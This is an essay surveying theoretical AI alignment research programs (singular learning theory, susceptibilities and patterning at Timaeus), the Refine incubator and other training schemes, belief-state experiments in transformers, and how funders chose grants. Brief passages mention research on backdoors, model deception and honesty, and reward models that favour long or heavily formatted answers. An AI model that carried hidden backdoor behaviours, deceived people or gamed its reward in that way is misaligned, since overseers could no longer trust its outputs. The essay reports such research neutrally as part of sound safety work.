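Timaeus began by hoping that important structures form in phase transitions. A critic objected that people use this term for any S-shaped loss curve, when in physics it means that a different state becomes the one with the lowest energy. Loss curves can be S-shaped for other reasons. Suppose a skill needs two parts, $a$ and $b$, and the loss is $(1-ab)^2$. If both start at 0.01, each improves slowly while the other is small. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the loss takes longer to fall from 1 to 0.9 than from 0.9 to 0.1. The critic suspected that induction heads form in a similar way.

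A co-author of the toy-network paper by Chen and colleagues replied that researchers can look for a Bayesian transition behind a sudden change by estimating whether the coefficient rises. The co-author conceded, however, that nobody had yet established such transitions in anything larger than toy networks.

In early 2024, Timaeus began using the term "developmental stages" because the changes it had found were not necessarily fast when measured in training steps. It also said it did not expect all structure to form in such stages. The new term is more accurate, but the claim is weaker, since a gradual change between two plateaus is much less distinctive than a sudden switch.

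In her review, Kosoy called the program one of the most interesting in alignment because it tackles deep learning directly and balances theory with experiment. But she would have focused it on generalization instead of phase transitions, for the same reasons that she seeks guarantees about generalization in her own theory. She thought singular learning theory still lacked a link between ideal Bayesian inference, which is infeasible to compute, and gradient descent or some other practical algorithm. She also thought it did not explain what makes neural networks special among singular models. If researchers filled both gaps, she wrote, singular learning theory would become the theory of deep learning.

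### Susceptibilities

Newer work comes closer to generalization by asking how the data shape a network's structure. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, introduced susceptibilities, which measure how a component would respond to a small shift in the training data. Let $\phi$ be the rise in loss when only that component's weights vary, $\ell$ the loss on one example and $L$ the average loss. The component's susceptibility to that example is

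$$\chi=-\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\;\ell-L]$$

where the covariance is over parameter settings sampled near the trained network. Suppose four samples give $\phi$ values of 1, 1, 3 and 3, and $\ell-L$ values of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The covariance is 1, so $\chi=-1$. Giving the example more weight would make the last two settings less likely, because they do badly on it, and the average of $\phi$ would fall. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of changing the data without retraining the network.

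In the 3-million-parameter language model, Baker and colleagues found that one of the main patterns in the susceptibilities linked repeated sequences in the text to the induction circuit. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, which has 14 million parameters. Text fragments with similar susceptibilities formed hundreds of clusters, including words that start sentences and fragments from mathematics and code. Half of the clusters matched features that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. This is good evidence that the clusters are real, but it also means an existing method can find many of the same patterns.

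### Patterning

Patterning uses susceptibilities in reverse. Researchers choose a change they want in the network and calculate which data should produce it. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, first used it to control the induction circuit. They retrained the small language model with the relevant fragments given zero, one, two or four times their normal weight. Induction heads almost never formed when the weight was zero. When it was four times normal, they formed earlier, and the models often had three instead of the usual one or two. The theory predicted the direction of these changes, but it could also be guessed without the theory, since induction heads are useful for predicting repeated sequences. Counting repeated pairs of fragments would be a natural baseline.

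Their other experiment is more impressive. They trained transformers to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly nested, leaving out every string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in the wrong order. Networks could then get every training example right either by checking the nesting or just by counting. With equal losses, the free-energy formula makes a Bayesian learner's odds of nesting over counting roughly

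$$n^{\lambda_{\text{count}}-\lambda_{\text{nest}}}$$

Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that should change this difference, and added more of them. They trained 100 networks on each dataset and tested them on the missing strings, where a network that checks the nesting scores 1 and a network that counts scores 0. Networks trained on the original data averaged 0.31. Adding strings meant to make nesting more complex lowered the average to 0.004, and adding strings meant to make counting more complex raised it to 0.50.

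The first set of strings worked as intended, raising the nesting solution's coefficient and leaving the counting solution's almost unchanged. But the second set lowered both coefficients, especially nesting's, so the intervention succeeded for a reason the researchers had not planned. With the original data, some networks used nesting and others used counting, which is also hard to reconcile with the Bayesian odds. If the coefficients differ by 1, those odds are 10,000 to 1 with 10,000 samples. The theory predicted well which way the networks would shift, but not how many would use each solution.

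### Larger models

The estimates for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters come from *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, which relates the coefficient to how compressible a network is. The paper includes a proof that, for a certain way of encoding data with a model, the extra code length depends on $\lambda$. This supports using $\lambda$ as a measure of complexity but does not show what a network has learned.

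The most practical experiment used a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a network that scores answers so that developers can train a language model to produce better ones. Reward models tend to prefer long and elaborately formatted answers. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, tried to remove this bias by changing the weights of 74,508 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They used a benchmark whose hard questions pair a correct answer with a longer or more formatted wrong one. In its easy questions, style favours the correct answer, and in its normal questions, the styles match. They aimed to raise the loss on easy questions and lower it on hard ones, using either three overall targets or fifteen separate targets for different subjects. These are the average accuracies over five runs:

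| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

With three targets, the bias disappeared on the chat questions, where accuracy was about 66% on both easy and hard ones. The bias hardly changed on the coding questions. Accuracy on normal questions did not improve, so the model relied less on style but was no better at judging content.

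As a side effect, the three-target version lowered accuracy from 96% to 52% on the easy questions about harmless requests that sound dangerous. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those pairs to their normal weight removed about two-thirds of the drop without reducing the benefit on hard questions.

The theory supplied the direction of the change, but the researchers tried several targets and strengths before settling on the ones they used. The changes were too large for the method's linear approximation to hold, and Wang and colleagues describe its success at that strength as an empirical finding. They consulted both benchmarks when choosing the targets and strengths, so neither was a fully independent test.

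Changing the weights according to length alone, the simplest alternative, worked far worse. A rival method, SteerRM, gained up to 13.2 percentage points on hard questions in a different reward model by suppressing formatting features, with no retraining. Patterning gained 14.2, but calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours of computing on B200 chips, and each new target required retraining. Some of that computation can be reused, because the same weights gained 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family and 13.6 in a 27-billion-parameter one, though only 2.8 in a model from another family. Better data can achieve much more. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model trained on a far larger set of preferences reached 93.5% on hard questions.

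As far as the published work shows, none of these experiments has changed how a company trains a deployed model. Wang and colleagues write that the industry still deals with such biases mainly by collecting and curating preference data. They had not yet used their reward model to train a language model, a test that would show whether the correction carries over to the answers people see.

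## Refine and other small programs for training conceptual researchers

Several theoretical alignment programs, including Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, began with one or two people who kept working on an unusual idea. In 2022, Adam Shimi tried to produce more people like them by running Refine, a three-month incubator for new researchers at the company Conjecture. The Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable grantmaker, paid for it. Refine had a single cohort of five people, from August to October.

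### The case for an incubator

Shimi explained his reasoning in Conjecture's *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022). He thought that no existing approach looked like a full solution, and that the history of science showed that hard discoveries tend to come from combining many partial views, including mistaken ones. So he wanted many more people to work on alignment from very different angles.

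Shimi thought existing training worked against this. Newcomers usually learned from an established researcher and absorbed that person's view of the problem along with the technical knowledge. He called this the "accelerated PhD" model and gave the mentoring program SERI MATS (now MATS) as his main example. People who tried to start alone got almost no feedback. Many also believed, wrongly in his opinion, that they first had to know the whole literature or master mathematics, philosophy or machine learning.

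Refine borrowed its format from startup incubators such as Y Combinator. Shimi acted as a "generalist" mentor, someone who could criticize almost any approach and was not recruiting for an agenda of his own. He looked first for applicants who were "relentlessly resourceful", Paul Graham's phrase for startup founders who keep trying new things until something works. His second priority was access to unusual ideas, and his last was an understanding of alignment.

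He chose Paul Bricman, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, Tamsin Leake, Linda Linsefors and Chin Ze Shen. Four came from continental Europe and one from Southeast Asia. Two already knew the field well, two had thought a lot about alignment on their own, and one was fairly new to it.

Before the program began, the group read five accounts of the alignment problem, including Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?*. They were to spend the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on why alignment is hard to study. For the other ten weeks, participants would repeatedly propose ideas, and Shimi would discuss each idea's assumptions, its limits and what might be useful in it even if it failed. If an idea looked worth extending, the participant would pursue the questions it raised. If not, they would write up what they had learned and start on another.

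The participants published about 25 posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for discussing alignment research. Chin, who had worked as an engineer in the oil and gas industry for more than a decade, asked what would happen if people treated AI safety like an engineering safety problem. Bricman wrote about tying a network's internal representations to human ones, and about benchmarking alignment proposals on risk scenarios. Gietelink Oldenziel wrote "All the posts I will never write".

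### Zero out of five

A few weeks after the cohort finished, Shimi published *What I Learned Running Refine* (2022) and scored the program 0 out of 5 on its goal of producing new researchers with agendas radically different from existing ones. Two participants were pursuing their own ideas, but neither was radically different from established approaches. Of the other three, one was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted to learn more before working directly on alignment.

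Shimi thought he hadn't targeted his recruiting well enough. He had advertised mainly on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two overlapping communities that already supplied many alignment researchers, so he had little chance of finding a linguist or a sociologist. He also decided that independent researchers need to want to start conceptual work at once, be able to bear the emotional and material difficulties of working alone, generate their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and learn from them. Most of the five did well on these four traits, but each needed to improve on at least one.

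The sessions had mostly consisted of feedback and discussion of two of Shimi's ideas about alignment. This is awkward for a program meant to protect newcomers from a mentor's view of the problem. Even a generalist with no agenda to pass on has opinions about what the problem is, and one person was mentoring everyone in the program.

If he ran Refine again, Shimi would begin with structured exercises, a search for holes in existing models of alignment, and a broad tour of current research. These changes would make the program more like ordinary training. He had earlier dismissed the idea that newcomers must know all the literature, and a tour would cover much less than that, but he now seemed to think that useful new ideas require more background than he had assumed.

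He gave three reasons for not planning a second cohort. Aiming properly at the target would take much more effort. MATS was already training conceptual researchers well and seemed willing to adopt some of Refine's ideas. He also thought his other work at Conjecture, on how researchers come to know things about alignment, was more fundamental and more neglected.

Shimi had also begun to doubt that creating new researchers was the right goal, because it leaves the hardest question, what anyone should do to solve alignment, to the next generation. He thought the goal might be right if there were plenty of time for the investment to grow, or if he had no ideas of his own. But the alternative he chose was hardly safer. Conjecture's *Methodological Therapy* admits that his team had so far failed to explain, to outsiders or to itself, how its work would quickly improve alignment research.

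Others said little about how well Refine had worked. Conjecture (2022), in a retrospective on its own first eight months, agreed that the program had missed its goal and said it had been better at building the field than at producing research. Five established researchers (Steven Byrnes, Evan Hubinger, Vanessa Kosoy, Ramana Kumar and John Wentworth) had promised to look at the work of at least a few participants. Shimi reported that several alignment researchers thought the participants had gained a deep understanding of the problem. He also reported negative feedback, but he didn't name the sources of either.

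Posts by Refine participants got a lukewarm response on the AI Alignment Forum. The forum's *Refine* page lists eight of them, with scores between 12 and 23, compared with 45 for Shimi's call for applicants and 51 for his post-mortem. Five of the eight had no comments there, which supports his complaint that newcomers struggle to get feedback. Scores also depend on how well known an author is, so they are a poor measure of quality.

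Five people are too few to test the method in any case. Suppose a superb program gave each participant a one in ten chance of producing a radically new agenda. The chance that none of five would do so is

$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

So an excellent program would usually produce no successes in a cohort. Even with a true success rate of 45%, about one cohort in twenty would have none.

### The participants since 2022

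Gietelink Oldenziel has probably had the most influence on theoretical alignment. In forum posts in 2023, he announced a workshop on singular learning theory in April, published "Towards Developmental Interpretability" in July, and announced the launch of Timaeus in October. He later announced the ILIAD conferences on theoretical alignment and the training programs that grew out of them. Developmental interpretability was a new alignment agenda, but he developed it with others, from mathematics that Watanabe had already worked out.

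Leake founded Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations, in 2023. Its main project was QACI (question-answer counterfactual intervals), an attempt to define an AI's goal mathematically through the answer a person would have given if someone had asked them a different question at a particular past time. In the founding statement, Leake expected significant progress within months to years and said that several promising researchers intended to work full time. Of the five outcomes, Orthogonal is the closest to what Shimi wanted, an organization built around its founder's unusual agenda. But the statement is only evidence of an ambition, and QACI has not had a series of experiments comparable to the developmental program's.

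Bricman moved from conceptual work to evaluating models. Evaluators may want to test whether a model knows how to make a biological weapon, but publishing the correct answers would spread that knowledge. In *Hashmarks*, Bricman (2023) proposed publishing only a cryptographic hash of each answer, a scrambled version that lets anyone check a guess but is impractical to reverse unless the answer is easy to guess. His company Straumli received $400,000 to build a benchmark of how well language-model agents carry out cyberattacks, according to Open Philanthropy's *Straumli LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*.

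Chin became a founding member of the AI Standards Lab, which turns research into text for technical standards that support laws such as the EU AI Act. His Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative profile, *Chin Ze Shen*, describes his work on how advanced AI could cause harm and whether existing standards would prevent it. This work is close to the subject of his posts at Refine and to his earlier career. Linsefors continued to help train others, and is listed as a mentor for AFFINE, a month-long alignment seminar held in 2026.

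Shimi's score of zero was fair for what the five had produced by the end of 2022. With four more years of evidence, it could be raised to one or perhaps two, depending on how much credit Gietelink Oldenziel gets for a joint agenda and how different QACI is from earlier work. Shimi also predicted that most of the participants would go on to make relevant contributions, and that has held up better than one would expect from the score. Conjecture's judgment that Refine was better at building the field has also held up, since most of what followed was organizations, conferences, standards and evaluations.

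None of this shows how much Refine contributed. Two of the five already knew the field well, and all five were determined enough to apply for an unproven program with no guarantee of a job afterwards, so they might have done much the same without it.

### Other ways to train theorists

PIBBSS, since renamed Principles of Intelligence, recruits scientists from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology and economics, and pairs them with mentors in AI safety. MATS offers apprenticeships across AI safety. Iliad, which describes itself as an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, runs conferences, courses and fellowships. AFFINE tries to teach people to think about the whole alignment problem before they choose a part to work on.

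| Program | Aim | Length | Main source of guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refine, 2022 | New, independent agendas | 3 months | One generalist mentor |
| PIBBSS fellowship, 2026 | Projects that connect another science with AI safety | 3 months | A mentor in AI safety |
| PIBBSS × Iliad residency | A research proposal in applied mathematics | 6 weeks | Established mentors |
| Iliad Intensive, 2026 | A broad introduction to technical alignment | 3–4 weeks | Taught classes |
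| Iliad Fellowship, 2026 | Research in applied mathematics for alignment | 11–14 weeks | A mentor |
| MATS, autumn 2026 | Research in alignment, security and governance | 10 weeks | A mentor |
| AFFINE seminar, 2026 | A better understanding of the whole problem | 1 month | Mostly other participants |

The programs disagree about what the field lacks. Shimi thought it lacked different ideas, and wrote that much good conceptual work needs only basic mathematics. Iliad selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength. This should produce more people who can prove theorems within existing agendas, but it is less likely to produce the unorthodox thinkers Refine was looking for. Dovetail's 2026 fellowship is even narrower. Its research is all pure mathematics, much of it about world models in agents, with no machine learning, although Dovetail expects the theorems to apply to machine-learning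 systems.

Theory is a small part of MATS, though Wentworth and Kosoy have both mentored there. For autumn 2026, MATS offered each fellow $8,000 a month for computing on top of a $5,000 stipend, and most of the mentors' organizations it named were AI companies or other groups known for experiments or forecasting. A commenter who had attended the 2021–22 pilot recalled a more open-ended program that put more emphasis on diversity. Shimi said the main benefit of Refine that he didn't expect MATS to provide was reaching people with very different backgrounds. He hoped PIBBSS might do this, but noted that even PIBBSS had trouble recruiting from the social sciences.

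### Conferences and courses

About 120 people attended the first ILIAD conference, in Berkeley in August and September 2024. The announcement listed sessions on singular learning theory, agent foundations and causal incentives, with speakers including Murfet, Hoogland, Everitt, Wentworth and Kosoy, so people from most of the main theoretical programs could criticize one another's work in person. For the 2025 conference, ODYSSEY, ILIAD again planned for more than 100 people and let attendees lead most of the sessions.

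The organizers also wanted a place to publish work that is too abstract for machine-learning conferences and needs more careful review than a forum provides. The first issue of the conference proceedings contained nine workshop papers. It appeared more than eight months after the conference, though the organizers thought it should take two months at most. They had randomly assigned each person who submitted a paper two others to review, so people often judged work outside their expertise. ILIAD's organizers still considered the overall quality good. For the second issue, they planned to pay about $200 for a useful review and twice that for an exceptional one. They also planned to have a reviewer write a second abstract for each accepted paper, telling readers what an expert thought of it.

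The main goal of a separate six-week residency with PIBBSS was a research proposal, according to the listing *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad*. Iliad then divided the residency into a month-long course, the Intensive, and a three-month fellowship, explaining that fellows needed enough time to produce substantial research. Later in 2026 it added three more fellowship cohorts to bring people in faster, on the grounds that little time remained before powerful AI. Shimi thought that having little time was a reason to stop training people and work on the problem directly. By early December 2026, the autumn fellowship had only just ended and the November and December cohorts were still under way, so it was too early to judge this disagreement by their results.

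### A month without required output

AFFINE's organizers shared Shimi's worry about mentors but also blamed deadlines. They argued that anyone who must show results within a few months will accept somebody else's framing of alignment and work on a manageable piece of it. So they brought thirty people together for a month and told them nobody would judge their output.

The participants didn't believe it at first, and tried to work out what the organizers secretly wanted so they could do that. The organizers eventually solved the problem by telling participants plainly that they were there for ambitious theory and were not expected to make significant progress on anything within the month. An app let people advertise topics they could explain, and most of the teaching took place between participants. Next time, the organizers want a clearer curriculum that starts with the hard problems, fewer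 scheduled activities and a regular mentor for each person.

Some participants wanted careers in governance or public communication. The organizers first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, but these participants later said the seminar had been much more useful to them than governance events. Helping them could turn out to be one of the seminar's better results, though the organizers weren't aiming for it.

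Refine and AFFINE took opposite approaches to the same problem. Refine's participants wrote many short pieces that others could criticize. AFFINE's participants worked mostly on whiteboards, which may be better for thinking but leaves outsiders almost nothing to assess.

### Belief states inside a transformer

One line of research that grew partly out of these programs produced a clear experimental result. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, later founded the research organization Simplex. In 2024, they and three co-authors, including Gietelink Oldenziel, published evidence that transformers represent beliefs about the hidden process that generates their data. Shai started the work on a separate grant and did much of it as a PIBBSS affiliate, and Riechers was at MATS for part of it.

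Their theory came from computational mechanics, a branch of physics that studies how much an observer must remember about the past to predict the future. Imagine a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, with probability 0.05 each. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state 85% of the time and is each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who knows these rules but sees only the letters can assign a probability $b_i$ to each state $i$. After seeing a letter $x$, the observer should update to

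$$b'_j=\frac{P(x\mid j)\sum_i b_i\,P(i\to j)}{\sum_k P(x\mid k)\sum_i b_i\,P(i\to k)}$$

If the observer starts with equal probabilities and sees "A", the belief becomes 85% A, 7.5% B and 7.5% C. If "B" follows, it becomes about 36% A, 59% B and 5% C. If the letters come in the other order, the first two numbers swap, so the observer has to track the order of the letters, not just count them. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. The researchers used a process of this kind in which the points reached by all possible sequences form a fractal.

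They trained a small transformer to predict the next letter, without giving it the rules or any information about the hidden states. They then fitted a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle. Under this map, the activity on different sequences reproduced the fractal, which had emerged gradually during training.

A network that represented only the odds of the next letter would produce the same picture, because in the machine above the probability that the next letter is $k$ is about $0.114+0.659\,b_k$. The researchers therefore used a second process, which generates bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if those two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. The network distinguished between beliefs that gave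 the same odds for the next bit, although the researchers had to combine the activity of several layers to see the full pattern.

This is good evidence that training on next-letter prediction can lead a network to represent more than the odds of the next letter. It is still far from a method for reading beliefs in a large language model. The researchers knew the process that generated their data, so they could calculate which beliefs to look for, but nobody has a comparable description of the process behind human writing. A linear map also shows only that the information is present, and further experiments would have to show how the network uses it.

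For training programs, the case supports recruiting experienced scientists from other fields. Shai and Riechers brought an existing theory with them and tested it on a new subject. This is close to the kind of new direction Refine wanted, but they had already learned to do research elsewhere. People also remember the case because it succeeded, so it can't show how often such programs succeed.

### What better evidence would look like

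Most of the published evidence is about how satisfied participants were. All five of Refine's participants said they would highly recommend it and that it had helped them more than whatever they would have done otherwise. A month after the AFFINE seminar, its participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10, and its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6. They were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. These are good signs for morale and friendships, but people can enjoy a month of intense conversation without becoming better researchers. AFFINE's organizers also warned against focusing too much on the numbers.

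Neither program compared its participants with similar people who had not attended. When a commenter asked Shimi for statistics on MATS or other programs for conceptual researchers, he knew of none, though he guessed that the MATS organizers had some. Follow-up also has to last for years, since an evaluation in November 2022 could not have counted Timaeus or Orthogonal, which did not exist yet.

A program with more good applicants than places could learn much more about its effect by drawing lots among those it considers about equally promising, then following both those admitted and those turned away for perhaps five years. Judges who didn't know who had attended would assess each person's best work and check whether researchers outside the program had built on it. Counting jobs in AI safety would not be enough, because a program can help someone get hired without improving their ideas.

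The main obstacle is sample size. Suppose 10% of comparable applicants would produce a useful new line of research without the program and 20% with it. Researchers would need about 200 people in each group, or nearly seven seminars the size of AFFINE, to have an 80% chance of detecting even that doubling at the usual 5% significance level. Several programs would have to agree on a common measure and pool their results. A smaller study could still test whether a program improves skills it claims to teach, for example by asking both groups to find flaws in an unfamiliar alignment proposal and having experts grade the answers blind.

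## What funders paid for and how peers ranked the programs

Most of the theoretical programs depend on a few philanthropic funders and, more recently, a government program and AI companies. Their grants show what informed people thought was worth funding despite the uncertainty. The funders' explanations of their decisions ranged from detailed to almost nonexistent.

### Timaeus, from a six-month trial to a merger

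In 2023, the future founders of Timaeus posted a proposal on Manifund, a website where people ask for charitable funding in public. They wanted six months to find out whether developmental interpretability was a viable research program, and expected it to produce concrete alignment techniques within two years. Four regrantors, experts who decide how to spend a budget from Manifund, contributed $143,200.

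Richardson (2025) explains why in *Reviewing AI safety regranting*. One of the four, Evan Hubinger, had mentored Timaeus's Jesse Hoogland at MATS, so he knew things about Hoogland that other donors didn't. Kosoy and Wentworth had also endorsed the agenda. Richardson, who works for Manifund and calls his assessments low-confidence, thinks the research has since confirmed that phase transitions exist and matter. That is too generous, because Timaeus said at its launch that nobody yet knew how common such transitions were, and within months it was using the weaker term "developmental stages".

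In 2024, Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 to apply the local learning coefficient to practical safety problems, and received $80,680. In the comments on Timaeus' *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, one supporter, Adam Gleave of the research nonprofit FAR.AI, praised the team but said he didn't understand singular learning theory well enough to judge it. He was somewhat sceptical, because other elegant theories of neural networks had explained less than people hoped. But if the theory was a dead end, he expected the team to notice and switch to something else. He also disclosed that he informally advised Timaeus and that Hoogland worked from FAR.AI's offices.

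Hoogland reported the results in August 2026. The proposal had four projects. The team never started the one on jailbreaking and never built the planned detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. It did not publish its work on evaluations as planned, although some of the ideas went into *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. The fourth project, on simplicity and deception, led to *You Are What You Eat* and to patterning. This is a reasonable return on 12% of the requested money, but it also shows that a grant proposal only loosely predicts what researchers will do.

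Timaeus later received much larger grants. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records a grant of $1,557,000, recommended by Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The stated reason was that singular learning theory might explain how training data and architecture determine a model's generalization, which "could lead to valuable applications in AI alignment". Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) lists two grants from this funder in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million.

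In 2026, Timaeus merged into Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant up to then. The grant is $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on successful hiring and on how much computing Resolution needs. Resolution and Coefficient Giving agreed on it within six weeks of their first conversation. Resolution wanted this much partly because AI companies have far more capital than nonprofits. It will spend the money mainly on computing and on researchers, whom it pays well above the nonprofit norm. A small part will go to grants for alignment researchers elsewhere.

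### Grants for theory without experiments

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives much of his money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). A panel of recommenders estimates how much good each additional dollar would do for each applicant. Software then allocates the money in turns, each on behalf of one recommender. If only one of six recommenders sees any value in an obscure mathematical program, the program's average rating might be too low to earn a grant, but that recommender can still fund it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) warns that its recommendations therefore don't represent the panel's average opinion.

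Unusual theory has done fairly well under this system. In 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and a related program, Lightspeed Grants, allocated $713,000 to Orthogonal, the agent foundations group that Tamsin Leake started after Refine, and $455,400 to Timaeus. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $593,000 for the research program of Sam Eisenstat, who developed the condensation theory of concepts. It also lists $258,000 for Wentworth, $230,000 for his collaborator David Lorell, $140,000 for Kosoy's group CORAL and $276,000 for Timaeus, though $206,000 of the Timaeus money depended on matching donations from others. These five amounts total about $1.5 million, or 4% of the $34.3 million that SFF recommended.

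The amounts depend heavily on who is on the panel. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), all of Timaeus's $343,000 that year came from the main group of six recommenders, and all of Eisenstat's $103,000 came from a separate group of three. In 2025, the group of three recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, the fellowship for scientists from other fields, while the main group recommended $12,000. The main group recommended $108,000 for Wentworth, and its members included Nate Soares, who had criticized Wentworth's theorems. SFF does not publish each recommender's share.

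A funder can think well of a project and still give it a small grant. One commenter on Manifund's post recalled reading that evaluators for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were less likely to support a project if they expected Coefficient Giving to fund it. That may explain why Timaeus got less than Eisenstat in 2025. SFF's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) estimates that SFF would have given Timaeus $450,000 more if it had had another $15 million to distribute.

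CORAL had spent about $400,000 in the year before Kosoy asked Manifund's donors to pay for a third researcher. The money came from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a donor lottery, the Long-Term Future Fund, MIRI and SFF. Kosoy names these funders without giving their reasons, and Coefficient Giving is not among them. Her request raised no money and drew no comments, so there is no record of anyone weighing the theory and rejecting it. Unlike Timaeus's first proposal, hers had no regrantor publicly vouching for the team, and it offered a trained researcher and new papers rather than an answer to a definite question in six months.

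Other people have received funding for work on infra-Bayesianism. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity, lists a grant to Paul Rapoport for independent work on how infra-Bayesian agents behave in populations.

### The Alignment Project's open competition

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project chose its grantees through a more conventional competition. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. Staff rated them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's abilities, and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then chose 60, fewer than 8% of the applications. The project had £27 million from ARIA and other government, corporate and philanthropic funders.

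Learning theory is one of UK AISI's research areas. Its *Learning Theory* argues that without a theory of training, developers are building AGI by trial and error in the hope of a good solution. It asks whether local learning coefficients can predict when a model will become more or less honest, and whether susceptibilities can show what change in the training data would produce a given change in behaviour. It also asks for guarantees like Kosoy's for agents that could run on the largest computers, with both planning and regret computable in a feasible time. This is close to Kosoy's frugal universal prior.

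The funded projects are much more varied than the theoretical programs in the alignment community. Economists at Yale and MIT, for example, are studying how to design rules and incentives for AI systems. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, to see whether it can steer training toward complex, aligned solutions and away from simple, misaligned ones. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues described the same problem using different mathematics, singular learning theory.

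About a fifth of the money came from OpenAI. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI says it wants to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale" as expected. It sees a need for conceptual work whose failures would be uncorrelated with its own. It says it has no influence over which projects win. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a regrantor gives a similar reason for a $25,000 grant. Some of the basic research that PIBBSS supports has little chance of paying off, but it might be critical if alignment turns out to be harder than the regrantor expects.

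### Experiments, people or scale

| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | Timaeus's founders | $143,200 | To test whether developmental interpretability is viable |
| 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | Orthogonal | $713,000 | General support |
| 2023 | SFF and Lightspeed Grants | Timaeus | $455,400 | General support |
| 2024 | Manifund donors | Timaeus | $80,680 | A capable team that would abandon a dead end (Gleave) |
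| 2024 | SFF | Timaeus | $343,000 | General support |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy | Timaeus | $1,557,000 | To understand what determines generalization |
| 2025 | SFF | Eisenstat, Wentworth and Lorell | $1,081,000 | General support |
| 2025 | SFF | Timaeus | $276,000 | General support |
| 2025 | SFF | CORAL | $140,000 | General support |
| Undated | Manifund donors | CORAL | $0 | None |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI | The Alignment Project | $7.5 million | Ideas that could matter if current methods fail |
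| Early 2026 | UK AISI and partners | 60 projects | From a fund of £27 million | Today's methods may not work for more capable systems |
| 2026 | Coefficient Giving | Resolution | $108 million, plus $52 million conditional | To give rigorous research a more equal footing with AI companies (Resolution's account) |

Funders' personal knowledge of the researchers best explains Timaeus's early grants. Hubinger had worked with Hoogland, and Gleave judged the team because he couldn't judge the theory. Relying on knowledge of the people is sensible when a theory takes months to learn, but it favours researchers who already know a funder.

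Experiments may have mattered more to Coefficient Giving. By the time of its first grants, Timaeus and its collaborators had published measurements on trained networks, and CORAL had nothing comparable. But two groups are too few to show a pattern, and Coefficient Giving's one-sentence reason for funding Timaeus mentions only the theory and its possible uses. Tallinn's grants to Orthogonal, Eisenstat and Wentworth show that at least one large donor will pay for theory without many experiments.

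Scale matters a great deal at the top of the table. Resolution's grant is 400 times what CORAL spent in a year and about 46 times what Coefficient Giving gave Timaeus in 2025. The conditions on the last $52 million concern growth and don't include a theorem or an experimental result. Coefficient Giving is also looking for founders to start other large efforts through its *Project Tailwind*, which it describes as a call for "ambitious AI safety initiatives". Resolution's founders were also well known to the field and combine theory with experiments, so we can't tell from this one grant whether scale, reputation or the combination of theory and experiments mattered most.

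Coefficient Giving does not neglect theory, though. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that it gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. That grant is less than a quarter of Resolution's total.

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects fortunes made in AI to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on those companies' valuations. On 30 November 2026, Coefficient Giving cited the expected growth in giving as a reason to spend faster on global health. It wants to create projects now that future donors can expand (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). The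 same reasoning would favour building a large alignment organization early, but Reid does not discuss AI safety grants.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million in its 2026 round and to announce its recommendations throughout the autumn. Lightcone Commons, a new platform that helps donors share the cost of grants, has completed its first round.

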